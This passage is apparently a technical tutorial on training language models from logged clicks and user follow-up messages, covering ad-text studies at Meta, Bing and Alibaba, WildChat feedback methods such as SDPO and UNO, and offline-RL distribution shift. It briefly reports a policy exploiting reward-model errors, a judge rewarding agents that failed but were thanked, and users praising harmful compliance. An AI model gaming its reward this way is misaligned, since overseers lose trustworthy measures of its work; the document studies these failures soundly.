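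A reward model can be useful even if its measured accuracy is only 57%. If every pair were like the one in the first row, a perfect reward model would agree with only 64% of the labels. A model that agreed with 57% of them would choose the truly better text in about 75% of pairs, assuming its mistakes were independent of the errors in the labels. The 75% is only an illustration, because the gap between the two texts varies from pair to pair and Jiang and colleagues don't report how the gaps are distributed.

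Random errors in the labels don't necessarily ruin the training either. Over many similar pairs, the better kind of text still wins more often, and the reward model learns a smaller difference in the right direction. But 7 million pairs contain less information than 7 million independent pairs would. An ad with five texts gives ten pairs, and if one text got extra clicks by chance, those clicks favor it in all four of its pairs.

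### From the reward model to the trial

Jiang and colleagues then used PPO to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to imitate good ads. The policy wrote new texts and the reward model scored them, so no Facebook user saw anything during training. The objective was

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\,\big]$$

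The researchers added the length penalty, with weight α, because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

Even with both penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of training steps, while the score kept rising. The researchers attribute this to the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. They therefore used an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). To choose it, they tracked the scores of a second reward model trained on a different part of the data, and asked a small number of people which texts they preferred. The second model can help detect errors specific to the first, but both learned from clicks on the same platform, so they probably share any bias in those clicks. The human check covers that risk, but the paper gives few details about it.

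Wang, Gu and colleagues had expected the same trouble at Bing and built more protection into the reward. They added a term for similarity to the human-written ad, and a penalty for attractive claims such as "free shipping" when neither the product page nor the human-written ad contained them. To find such claims, they listed the common words and word pairs that most raised the predicted click probability and reviewed the list by hand, so the penalty covers only claims that someone thought to include.

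Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Each advertiser got suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good ads. After adjusting for the advertisers' earlier CTRs and other characteristics, the researchers found a 6.7% higher CTR with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is good evidence that AdLlama raised the CTR, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Without the adjustment, the CTR was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model, a relative difference of 13%.

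Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But having more variations could raise an advertiser's CTR even if the average text were no better, because Meta's system shows the best-performing variation more often. The trial measured the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better wording.

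The trial also doesn't show that the ads sold more. Jiang and colleagues call CTR a proxy for the real goal, the share of impressions that lead to a purchase or a similar action. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give reliable labels. At a CTR of 3%, 2,000 impressions give 60 clicks. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, that is an expected 1.2 purchases, and labels based on such small counts would be close to random. The trial reports no effect on purchases. Every author was a current or former Meta employee.

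### Weighting the comparisons at Alibaba

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write product titles for Alibaba's shopping sites, using a method they call CTOP. Unlike Meta's system, theirs showed each product's competing titles with equal probability, so the comparisons were properly randomised. But most products had few views, which made noise a bigger obstacle.

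In a first attempt, the researchers collected 50,000 pairs in which a machine-written title had a higher CTR than the human one, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The model's titles beat the human ones for only 42.1% of products. To find out why, the researchers split the pairs by number of page views and trained a separate model on each group. They then tested each model on a separate set of products with many views, measuring how often it gave the winning title a higher probability than the losing one.

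| Page views in the training data | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 52.3% |
| 101 to 500 | 54.9% |
| More than 500 | 57.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that low-view pairs are unreliable, and the arithmetic supports this. If six titles share 100 page views, each gets about 17, and at a CTR of 3% about 60% of titles would get no clicks. A title could then win with a single click. But the test products all had many views, so the model in the last row also benefited from training on similar products. The table may therefore overstate the effect of noise.

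Their second attempt changed several things at once. In the first, the researchers had sampled candidate titles from one prompt at a high temperature, and the average title got worse as they drew more per product. This time they showed the model a successful title for a similar product and asked for one in the same style, producing five titles for each of 200,000 products. A two-week test on 5% of the sites' traffic yielded 500,000 winning pairs. A parallel group of users with the same share of traffic saw the same titles, so that the researchers could check whether each result would repeat.

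Each pair then got a weight, which multiplied its DPO loss:

$$w = \underbrace{2.5 \times \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}}_{\text{gain}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the parallel group agrees}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Here Δ is the winning title's lead in CTR over the human title, and Δ_max is the largest such lead for the same product. Suppose three titles lead by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and the parallel group confirms only the 0.5-point lead. Their gains are 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5, and their weights are 0.25, 1.25 and 1.25. The unconfirmed 1.0-point lead therefore has the same weight as the confirmed 0.5-point lead.

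The researchers compared the methods on a million other products, again against the human titles:

| Method | Products where it beat the human title | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a similar product's title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Plain DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
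| DPO with confidence and gain weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

With better candidates and ten times as many pairs, plain DPO rose from 42.1% in the first attempt to 56.0% here. The weights added another 4.2 points. A team with limited time should probably improve the candidates and collect more comparisons before it designs a weighting scheme, although the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. When Alibaba used CTOP for all its traffic from late 2024, the CTR was 1.11% higher than with human titles, and advertising revenue per thousand impressions was 1.02% higher. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the gain in deployment was about a quarter of the gain in the test.

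The confidence rule uses the second group rather crudely. For the earlier pair with true rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and with 2,000 impressions per title in each group, the two groups agree in about 54% of cases, and when they agree they are right 76% of the time. When they disagree, the results cancel out and give no evidence about which title is better, yet CTOP still gives the pair half its weight. Pooling the two groups' clicks would make the label right in 69% of all cases, without a separate rule.

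The gain weight has a different problem. The formula divides by the largest lead for the same product, so a product's top winner always gets the full 2.5, even if its lead was tiny or came from one lucky click. The live results suggest that the weight helps on average, but the researchers report no confidence intervals for the comparison.

In every training pair, the preferred title was machine-written and the rejected one was human-written, a further pattern that weights can't remove. DPO could therefore learn to avoid the style of human titles, which tended to be lists of keywords, without learning much about which machine-written titles people click on. Including pairs in which the human title won, or pairs of two machine-written titles, would help separate the two effects.

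### Choosing between pairs, rates and weights

Pairs are the best choice when the log contains two responses to the same prompt that similar users saw under the same conditions, and the developer only needs to know which is better. Any effect the two responses share then cancels out. However, a pair doesn't record the size of the difference, so texts with CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% produce the same label as texts with 3% and 6%.

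Pointwise rates are necessary when each prompt has only one response, as in most chat logs. They also help when the size of the effect matters, such as when a developer weighs extra clicks against a longer answer or a higher cost. The model then needs the position and other circumstances as inputs, as at Bing. It may also need recalibrating. The Bing team kept only two unclicked ads for every clicked one, so their model's average prediction would be about 33%, far above a typical CTR. This would distort any comparison with a cost, though it doesn't affect which ad scores higher.

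Rates from small samples need shrinking towards the average. In the log of three replies, C had 4 clicks from 20 displays, a CTR of 20%, against 15% for B and 11.1% overall. Adding 100 imaginary displays at the overall rate to each reply lowers C to 12.6% and B to 13.6%, which puts B ahead. The number 100 is arbitrary here, but with a larger log a developer can estimate it from how much the true CTRs vary between responses.

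Confidence weights make sense when some comparisons rest on far more impressions than others. A developer can calculate the confidence from the click counts, without a parallel group. If p is the estimated probability that y₁ is really better than y₂, and d is the difference between their scores, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(d) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

If two texts get 66 and 62 clicks from 2,000 impressions each, and nothing else is known about them, the probability p that the first has the higher true click rate is about 0.64. With 660 and 620 clicks from 20,000 impressions each, p is about 0.87. The reward model learns a small difference from the first pair and a larger one from the second, instead of treating both preferences as certain.

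These weights only account for chance differences in clicks. If users click on a text because it is at the top of the page or has a misleading headline, more impressions move p closer to 1, and the reward model learns the wrong preference with more confidence. Randomising positions removes the effect of position, but detecting misleading headlines requires a signal from after the click, such as a purchase, a quick return to the results page or a complaint.

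## Learning from what users write next

A reader who complains about a misleading headline can say what they had expected, which clicks can't show. Chat users often give this kind of feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Excluding opening requests, 55% of the messages were new requests, 36% were retries with feedback on the last response, 7% were retries without feedback, and under 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

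These shares depend on how well a model can classify the messages. Liu and colleagues labelled the follow-ups in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. It correctly classified only 55% of the messages as positive, negative or no feedback.

### What one exchange contains

Suppose a user asks for a notice that the office is closed on Friday, and the model writes four paragraphs. The user then asks for two lines. The model shortens the notice but adds that the office reopens on Saturday. The user corrects the day, then thanks the model for the third version.

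| Message | What a developer can extract | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: "Write a two-line notice that we're closed Friday" | A negative label for the first version, and the missing requirement (brevity) | Whether other users want notices this short |
| Correction: "No, we reopen on Monday" | A negative label for the second version, the exact word that was wrong, and its replacement | Whether the replacement applies to anyone else |
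| Thank-you: "Great, thanks" | A positive label for the third version | Which part the user liked, and whether they checked it |

The correction is the most specific of these messages and also the easiest to misuse. The original request didn't include the reopening day, so a model that trains on the corrected notice may learn to write "Monday" for every office. It would be better for the model to learn to leave the day out or ask for it, but the user never said to do either.

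### Training on a label

The simplest method uses only whether the user's next message was positive or negative. A classifier labels each response good or bad based on that message, and training makes the good responses more probable and the bad ones less. Liu and colleagues did this with KTO, which needs one label per response rather than pairs of responses to compare. Training on labels from WildChat raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, from 3.09 to 5.08. Vicuna-7B, which started out stronger, went from 6.09 to 6.15 and got slightly worse on harder questions.

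Praise was an unreliable label. In LMSYS, a log from a website where people compare chat models, Liu and colleagues found that many users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, apparently to encourage it to continue. Training on that praise would weaken the model's safety rules.

People also thank an assistant that has failed. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that did simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. On a simulated shopping site, one judge counted polite remarks from customers who had given up as signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined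 to the level of a model that judged its own work. Kongsilp links the decline to a shortage of accepted attempts, since those accepted were still mostly genuine successes.

In a second test, simulated customers talked to a service agent but could not see whether it had made the change they wanted in the database. The judge classified their messages correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A better classifier would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

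### Rewriting the response

A second method uses the content of the message to produce a better response:

1. Find a message that criticises the response before it.
2. Give a model the request, the response and the criticism, and have it write a new response.
3. Discard the new response if a reward model scores it below the original.
4. Train the model to prefer the new response to the old one when it sees only what came before the criticism.

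The last step is usually DPO. The training prompt doesn't include the criticism, so the model has to learn to give the better response the first time.

A second attempt may be better than the first even without the user's help, so it is important to compare against a model that rewrites the response without seeing the criticism. Jin and colleagues ran both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using WildChat. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 then compared each trained model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations held back from training.

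| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the criticism | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the criticism | 52.0% |

The model gained about 14 of the 19.5 points without the users' criticism, and the criticism added about 6. On two standard benchmarks, the criticism added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Ten human participants preferred the model trained with criticism to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons, which confirms the total gain but doesn't show how much of it came from the criticism.

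Another weakness of the study is that it treated users' complaints about ChatGPT's responses as complaints about Llama's. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new responses for the training conversations. When a user had complained about the original response, training marked Llama's as the worse one. Some complaints would not fit the new responses, so the experiment may understate what a service could learn from complaints about its own model.

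Liu and colleagues made the same comparison with a stronger rewriter, GPT-4o-mini. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate its responses, without using the rejected originals. GPT-4 marked the results on MT-Bench and on WildBench, which contains longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
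|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but much worse scores than fresh answers on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. The targeted data may help only with easier tasks. Or, because WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. The second explanation fits the office notice well, since a habit of writing two lines helps when the request is vague but hurts when it asks for four paragraphs.

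Filtering the data seems to matter a great deal. When Jin and colleagues skipped it, the gain on users' own conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate filter called UNO. It turns each follow-up into explicit rules (such as "use a non-technical style"), rewrites the response to follow them, and groups similar cases. For each group, the model also predicts the rules without seeing the log. If its predictions are close to what users asked for, UNO trains a small add-on to the model directly on the rewrites. If they are not, or if the add-on performs badly in a check, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic predicts what a user would object to, and the unchanged model revises its draft accordingly.

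On a benchmark with simulated users, plain DPO on UNO's rewrites lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4 to 70.4 on tasks with short prompts and long answers. The full system raised the original score to 77.1, and most of that gain remained without the critic (76.4). The same rewrites could thus help or harm the model, depending on which ones were used to update its parameters. Wang and colleagues report that UNO also did best on real logs from WildChat, though a reward model did the judging there.

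### Conditioning the model on the message

Rewriting produces a whole new response, even if the user objected to only one word. A third method finds the words at fault by running the model over the old response twice, once with the user's reply in the prompt and once without. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) call it SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*.

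Let x be the conversation before the response, y the response and f the follow-up message. The prompt for the second run contains x and f, with an instruction to use the future message as a guide. The advantage of token i is then

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, f, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where y_{<i} stands for the tokens before it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet." and objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection and 0.05 with it. The comma's advantage is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. If "YES" itself goes from 0.70 to 0.75, its advantage is about +0.07. A policy-gradient step then makes the model less likely to continue after "YES" and leaves the answer almost unchanged.

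The same update follows from a loss that pulls the model without the message towards the model with it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means that the probabilities with the message stay fixed during the step. The gradient of each term is minus the average of A_i ∇ log π_θ over the tokens the model might write next, so both formulas give the same step on average. After training, the model behaves more as it would have with a message, even when it has none.

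For logged data, Kleine Buening and colleagues average this loss over the recorded conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the responses, and without those models' token probabilities, the researchers couldn't use importance weights to correct for the difference between them and the model being trained. They acknowledge that this biases the result. They trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback, and repeated the test with 14,000 random conversations.

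| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| After selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| After selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model as judge, while IFEval uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions about things like format and length. The gains on IFEval are small but harder to attribute to a judge model's preferences. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so SDPO's gains didn't come from copying those models. Shuffling the follow-up messages between conversations, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with star ratings,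 would be another good control.

If the next message is about something else, the two runs should give similar probabilities and the advantages should be near zero. The researchers show this for a user who gets a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4. But they point out that SDPO can't separate helpful messages from those meant to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

The feedback-conditional policy, which Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, keeps the feedback in the prompt permanently. In the same notation, its target is

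$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y)$$

where p(f | x, y) is the probability that response y would draw feedback f. This is Bayes' rule. Training places each piece of feedback before the request that led to it and maximises the average of log π_θ(y | x, f) over the log, so it is ordinary imitation with an extra line in the prompt. To get a good answer later, the developer puts praise in that line.

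Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and users praise 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Conditioning on praise raises the share of correct answers to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If users are polite and praise 60% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the share is only 27%.

Putting a complaint in the prompt has opposite effects in these two methods. The feedback-conditional policy has learned which responses draw that complaint, so it produces more such responses. SDPO prompts the model to use the complaint as guidance, so the model produces fewer. SDPO therefore depends on how well the model already follows such guidance, which may be why its results varied between models.

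Luo and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics problems, using GPT-5-nano to write the feedback. Training on fixed data raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating only correct solutions. With further rounds of new responses and fresh feedback, accuracy reached 38.7%, about the same as GRPO (38.4%). During these rounds, praise for conciseness made answers shorter and shorter until the researchers removed that praise. In a smaller configuration, feedback in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8%, and feedback in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%. So far the evidence for this method comes mostly from fresh data, and none of it comes from real users.

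### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether the feedback helps or whether the tests can detect that it does. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) replies directly to Liu and colleagues. The researchers had models revise flawed responses with and without feedback, then asked a judge that could see the feedback whether each revision had fixed the problem. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers inserted a known error into the responses, feedback raised the share by about 9 percentage points for Gemini and over 30 for Qwen.

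They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall, without pointing out the problem. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. The rest were ties or wins for the revision that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a judge tends to miss the errors that a similar model can't fix alone, and pays too much attention to style.

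A result from Liu and colleagues supports part of this. They had a reward model compare rewrites that used a complaint with fresh answers to the same LMSYS requests. The rewrites won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. But judge bias is a weaker explanation for the drop on WildBench, because the same judge scored MT-Bench, where the complaints helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revision. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but don't show that it does. Their check on real conversations is also weak, because human annotators agreed well with the judge about the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly about the real ones (0.24).

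Vague requests probably explain more of the WildBench result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and only 47.9% did. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They removed such cases before their tests, whereas Liu and colleagues describe no such step. Jin and colleagues kept personal preferences but put a summary of them in the prompt, so the model could learn to follow a preference only for users who have it. For a general model without such summaries, removing personal feedback looks safer.

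Users can also be wrong, and a mistaken correction looks much like a valid one. Training on it teaches the model to agree with mistaken users. Wang and colleagues observe that a model can't reliably distinguish a correction it doesn't yet understand from a false one, so UNO doesn't train directly on unexpected feedback. This protects the model from errors, but it also limits the use of the corrections that Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider most valuable, those the model could not have produced itself. Developers can separate valid feedback from false feedback using evidence from outside the conversation. If a user says that a program crashes, the developer can run it, and if a customer thanks an agent for a refund, the developer can check the database for it.

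## Why a fixed record misleads the model trained on it

Checking users' reactions against outside evidence makes a log more accurate, but training on an accurate log can still produce a worse model. The log describes how certain people reacted to what the old model wrote, and the developer needs to know how people will react to what the new model writes. The value of a policy π, meaning its average reward after release, is

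$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where ρ(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and r(x, y) is the average reward for response y. Distribution shift can enter through any of these factors:

- The new model writes different responses, so π changes, and the log may contain few reactions to those responses or none.
- Different people arrive, or the same people want different things, so ρ or r changes whichever model is in use.
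- The new model's behaviour alters what users ask for and reward, so ρ and r come to depend on π.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes gaps in the data from changes in the environment after collection.

A developer can partly correct for a change in the mix of users if the log records which group each user belongs to. Suppose students click on 12% of short answers and 8% of long ones, while lawyers click on 4% and 14%. If 80% of the logged users are students, short answers have the higher overall click rate, 10.4% compared with 9.2%. If the service later has equal numbers of each group, long answers have the higher rate, 11% compared with 8%. Reweighting the logged groups to equal shares gives the right result. It wouldn't help if the students' tastes had changed, because the log contains only their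 old reactions.

A model's effect on its users is harder to predict from a log, because the people in the log had not used the new model. If it gives unreliable legal answers, people may stop asking it legal questions. Its average reward could then rise even though it has become less useful.

In long conversations and agent tasks, the model's actions immediately affect its next input. A coding agent that edits the wrong file then has to work in a project unlike any in the log. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier result on imitation learning, in which the log even supplies the correct action for every recorded situation. If the model errs with probability ε in familiar situations, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also collect correct actions for the situations it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps,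 a model that recovers from every mistake makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that gets everything wrong after its first mistake makes about 4.9. The second figure is a worst case, and an agent that reads error messages will often recover.

Most of the theory assumes that ρ and r stay fixed. It therefore covers only the change in responses.

### Luck among rare replies

In the log of three replies, C had the highest click-through rate, so a developer who picks the highest observed rate will show C to everyone. But C's 20% rests on 4 clicks from 20 displays. If its true rate were 8%, it would still get four or more clicks about 7% of the time:

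$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.08^k\, 0.92^{20-k} \approx 0.07$$

The developer would then expect a CTR of 20% and get 8%, which is worse than the 11.1% that the old model earned.

A 7% risk might be acceptable for one reply, but a language model can write many rare ones. With ten such replies, each with 20 displays and a true rate of 8%, the chance that at least one gets four or more clicks is 52%. With 50 replies, it is 97%. The errors in the individual rates average out to zero, but picking the highest rate favors replies whose rates are overestimated. Logging more traffic doesn't fix this if new rare replies appear as fast as the old ones gain displays.

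A more careful developer could rank the replies by a low estimate of each rate, such as the observed rate minus two standard errors.

| Reply | Displays | CTR | Standard error | CTR minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 10% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| B | 180 | 15% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 8.9% | 2.1% |

This rule selects B. Researchers call the approach pessimism because it estimates each option's value near the bottom of the range that the data allow. C might still be the best reply. If its rate stayed at 20%, its low estimate would exceed B's after about 60 displays, but offline training can't provide the 40 additional displays needed.

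The result depends on the size of the penalty. The usual standard error is useless for very small counts, since a reply with one display and one click has a standard error of zero and would win with 100%. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a penalty that depends only on the number of displays N:

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{4 \log(2SA/\delta)}{N}}$$

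S is the number of different prompts, A is the number of possible responses to each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With one prompt, three replies and δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.15 for reply A, 0.33 for reply B and 0.98 for reply C. Reply A now ranks first, and the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.04 would show it 99% of the time. Going by the observed rates, that policy would have a CTR of about 10%, lower than the old model's.

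This penalty allows for rewards much noisier than clicks, so a practitioner would use a smaller one. But even the standard version for rewards between 0 and 1 puts A slightly ahead of B. The proofs justify subtracting more from rarely shown replies, but they don't give a good setting for a particular log.

Too much pessimism can also hinder later training. Ni and colleagues argue that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, further training may struggle to recover it, even when new experience would have shown it to be good. They make this argument in a position paper and don't test it experimentally, but it fits the earlier point that a service learns nothing about replies it never shows.

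### Untried actions in Q-learning

Picking the maximum does more damage when a task has several steps. Q-learning, a common method for games and robots, trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that follows if the system takes action a in state s. For each recorded step, the network's training target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s′ is the next state and γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. The log supplies r and s′, but the maximum runs over all available actions, including those that nobody tried in s′. For these the network has to extrapolate, and the maximum tends to select an action that it overrates. The inflated value then enters the target for the step before, where another maximum inflates it further.

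Suppose a task ends in success (reward 1) half the time, whatever the system does. If the network estimates the value of ten actions with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages 0.65 instead of 0.5. If the same overestimate is added at each of five steps, with no discounting, the estimate at the start is about 1.27, an impossible success rate of 127%.

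A system that can act will try an action it has overrated, get less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. A system trained offline can't try the action, so more training on the same log can't correct the error.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error and demonstrates it with a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from the same data. The only difference was that one of them had chosen the actions in that data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, the log held a million steps from an expert, and the offline learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern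 on Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on a fixed log did worse than the policy that had produced it.

A chat model trained on single responses has no chain of targets, so errors don't build up over steps. But training still searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, so it can favor ones that the reward model overrates. For example, the score of Meta's ad model kept rising as its ads became repetitive or irrelevant.

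### Importance weights

When the log does contain the relevant responses, importance weights can correct for how often the old model gave them. With μ for the logging policy, the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The earlier propensity estimate weights each logged reward by π/μ. Since μ times π/μ is π, the weighted rewards average out to the new policy's reward on the same prompts. The correction fails where μ is zero because, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, reweighting cannot supply data that the record lacks.

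Even when μ is never zero, the product causes a practical problem because it can become very large or very small over a long answer. If the new model gives each token 1.05 times its old probability, the weight after 100 tokens is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. At 0.95 times, it is about 0.006. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, a ratio of only 1.001 per token gives a weight of about 22,000.

Weights average 1 over the logging policy's responses, because the new policy's probabilities add up to 1. Long responses therefore tend to produce a great many weights near zero and a few enormous ones. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. The useful size of a log of N responses is then about

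$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum w\big)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx N e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

The effective sample size is 37% of the log for responses of 100 tokens, but only about 45 out of a million for responses of 1,000 tokens. Clipping the largest weights reduces the variance but adds bias, as it does when correcting for position bias.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the record contains the responses that a policy would give. Two common measures both use the importance weight:

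$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \qquad\qquad C^{\pi}_{\max} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

$C^{\pi}$ averages the weight over the new policy's responses, while $C^{\pi}_{\max}$ takes the largest weight. Both equal 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and larger values mean poorer coverage. In the log of three replies, both coefficients are 1.25 for a policy that always gives A, 5.6 for one that always gives B, and 50 for one that always gives C. Dividing the 1,000 rows by these numbers gives 800, 180 and 20, the number of times each reply was displayed. The coefficients therefore measure coverage as display counts do, but they also work when prompts never repeat. A policy that always gave a fourth reply, one the old model never gave, would have an infinite coefficient.

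$C^{\pi}$ also limits how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let Δ be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on responses from the logging policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^{2}\right]\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\Delta^2\big]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$$

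If ε is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 for a policy with a coefficient of 4, but it could be as high as 0.5 for a policy with a coefficient of 100. An error of 0.5 is large enough to hide any difference a developer is likely to care about.

Theorists classify methods by which policies the record must cover. Some methods need all-policy coverage, which means the record covers every policy that training might produce, good or bad. Others need only single-policy coverage, which means it covers the good policy that the developer hopes to match. Suppose B really is the best reply. A pessimistic method needs B to have been shown often enough, because its penalties keep rarely shown replies from winning. A method that trusts the observed averages needs every reply to have been shown often enough that none looks best by luck.

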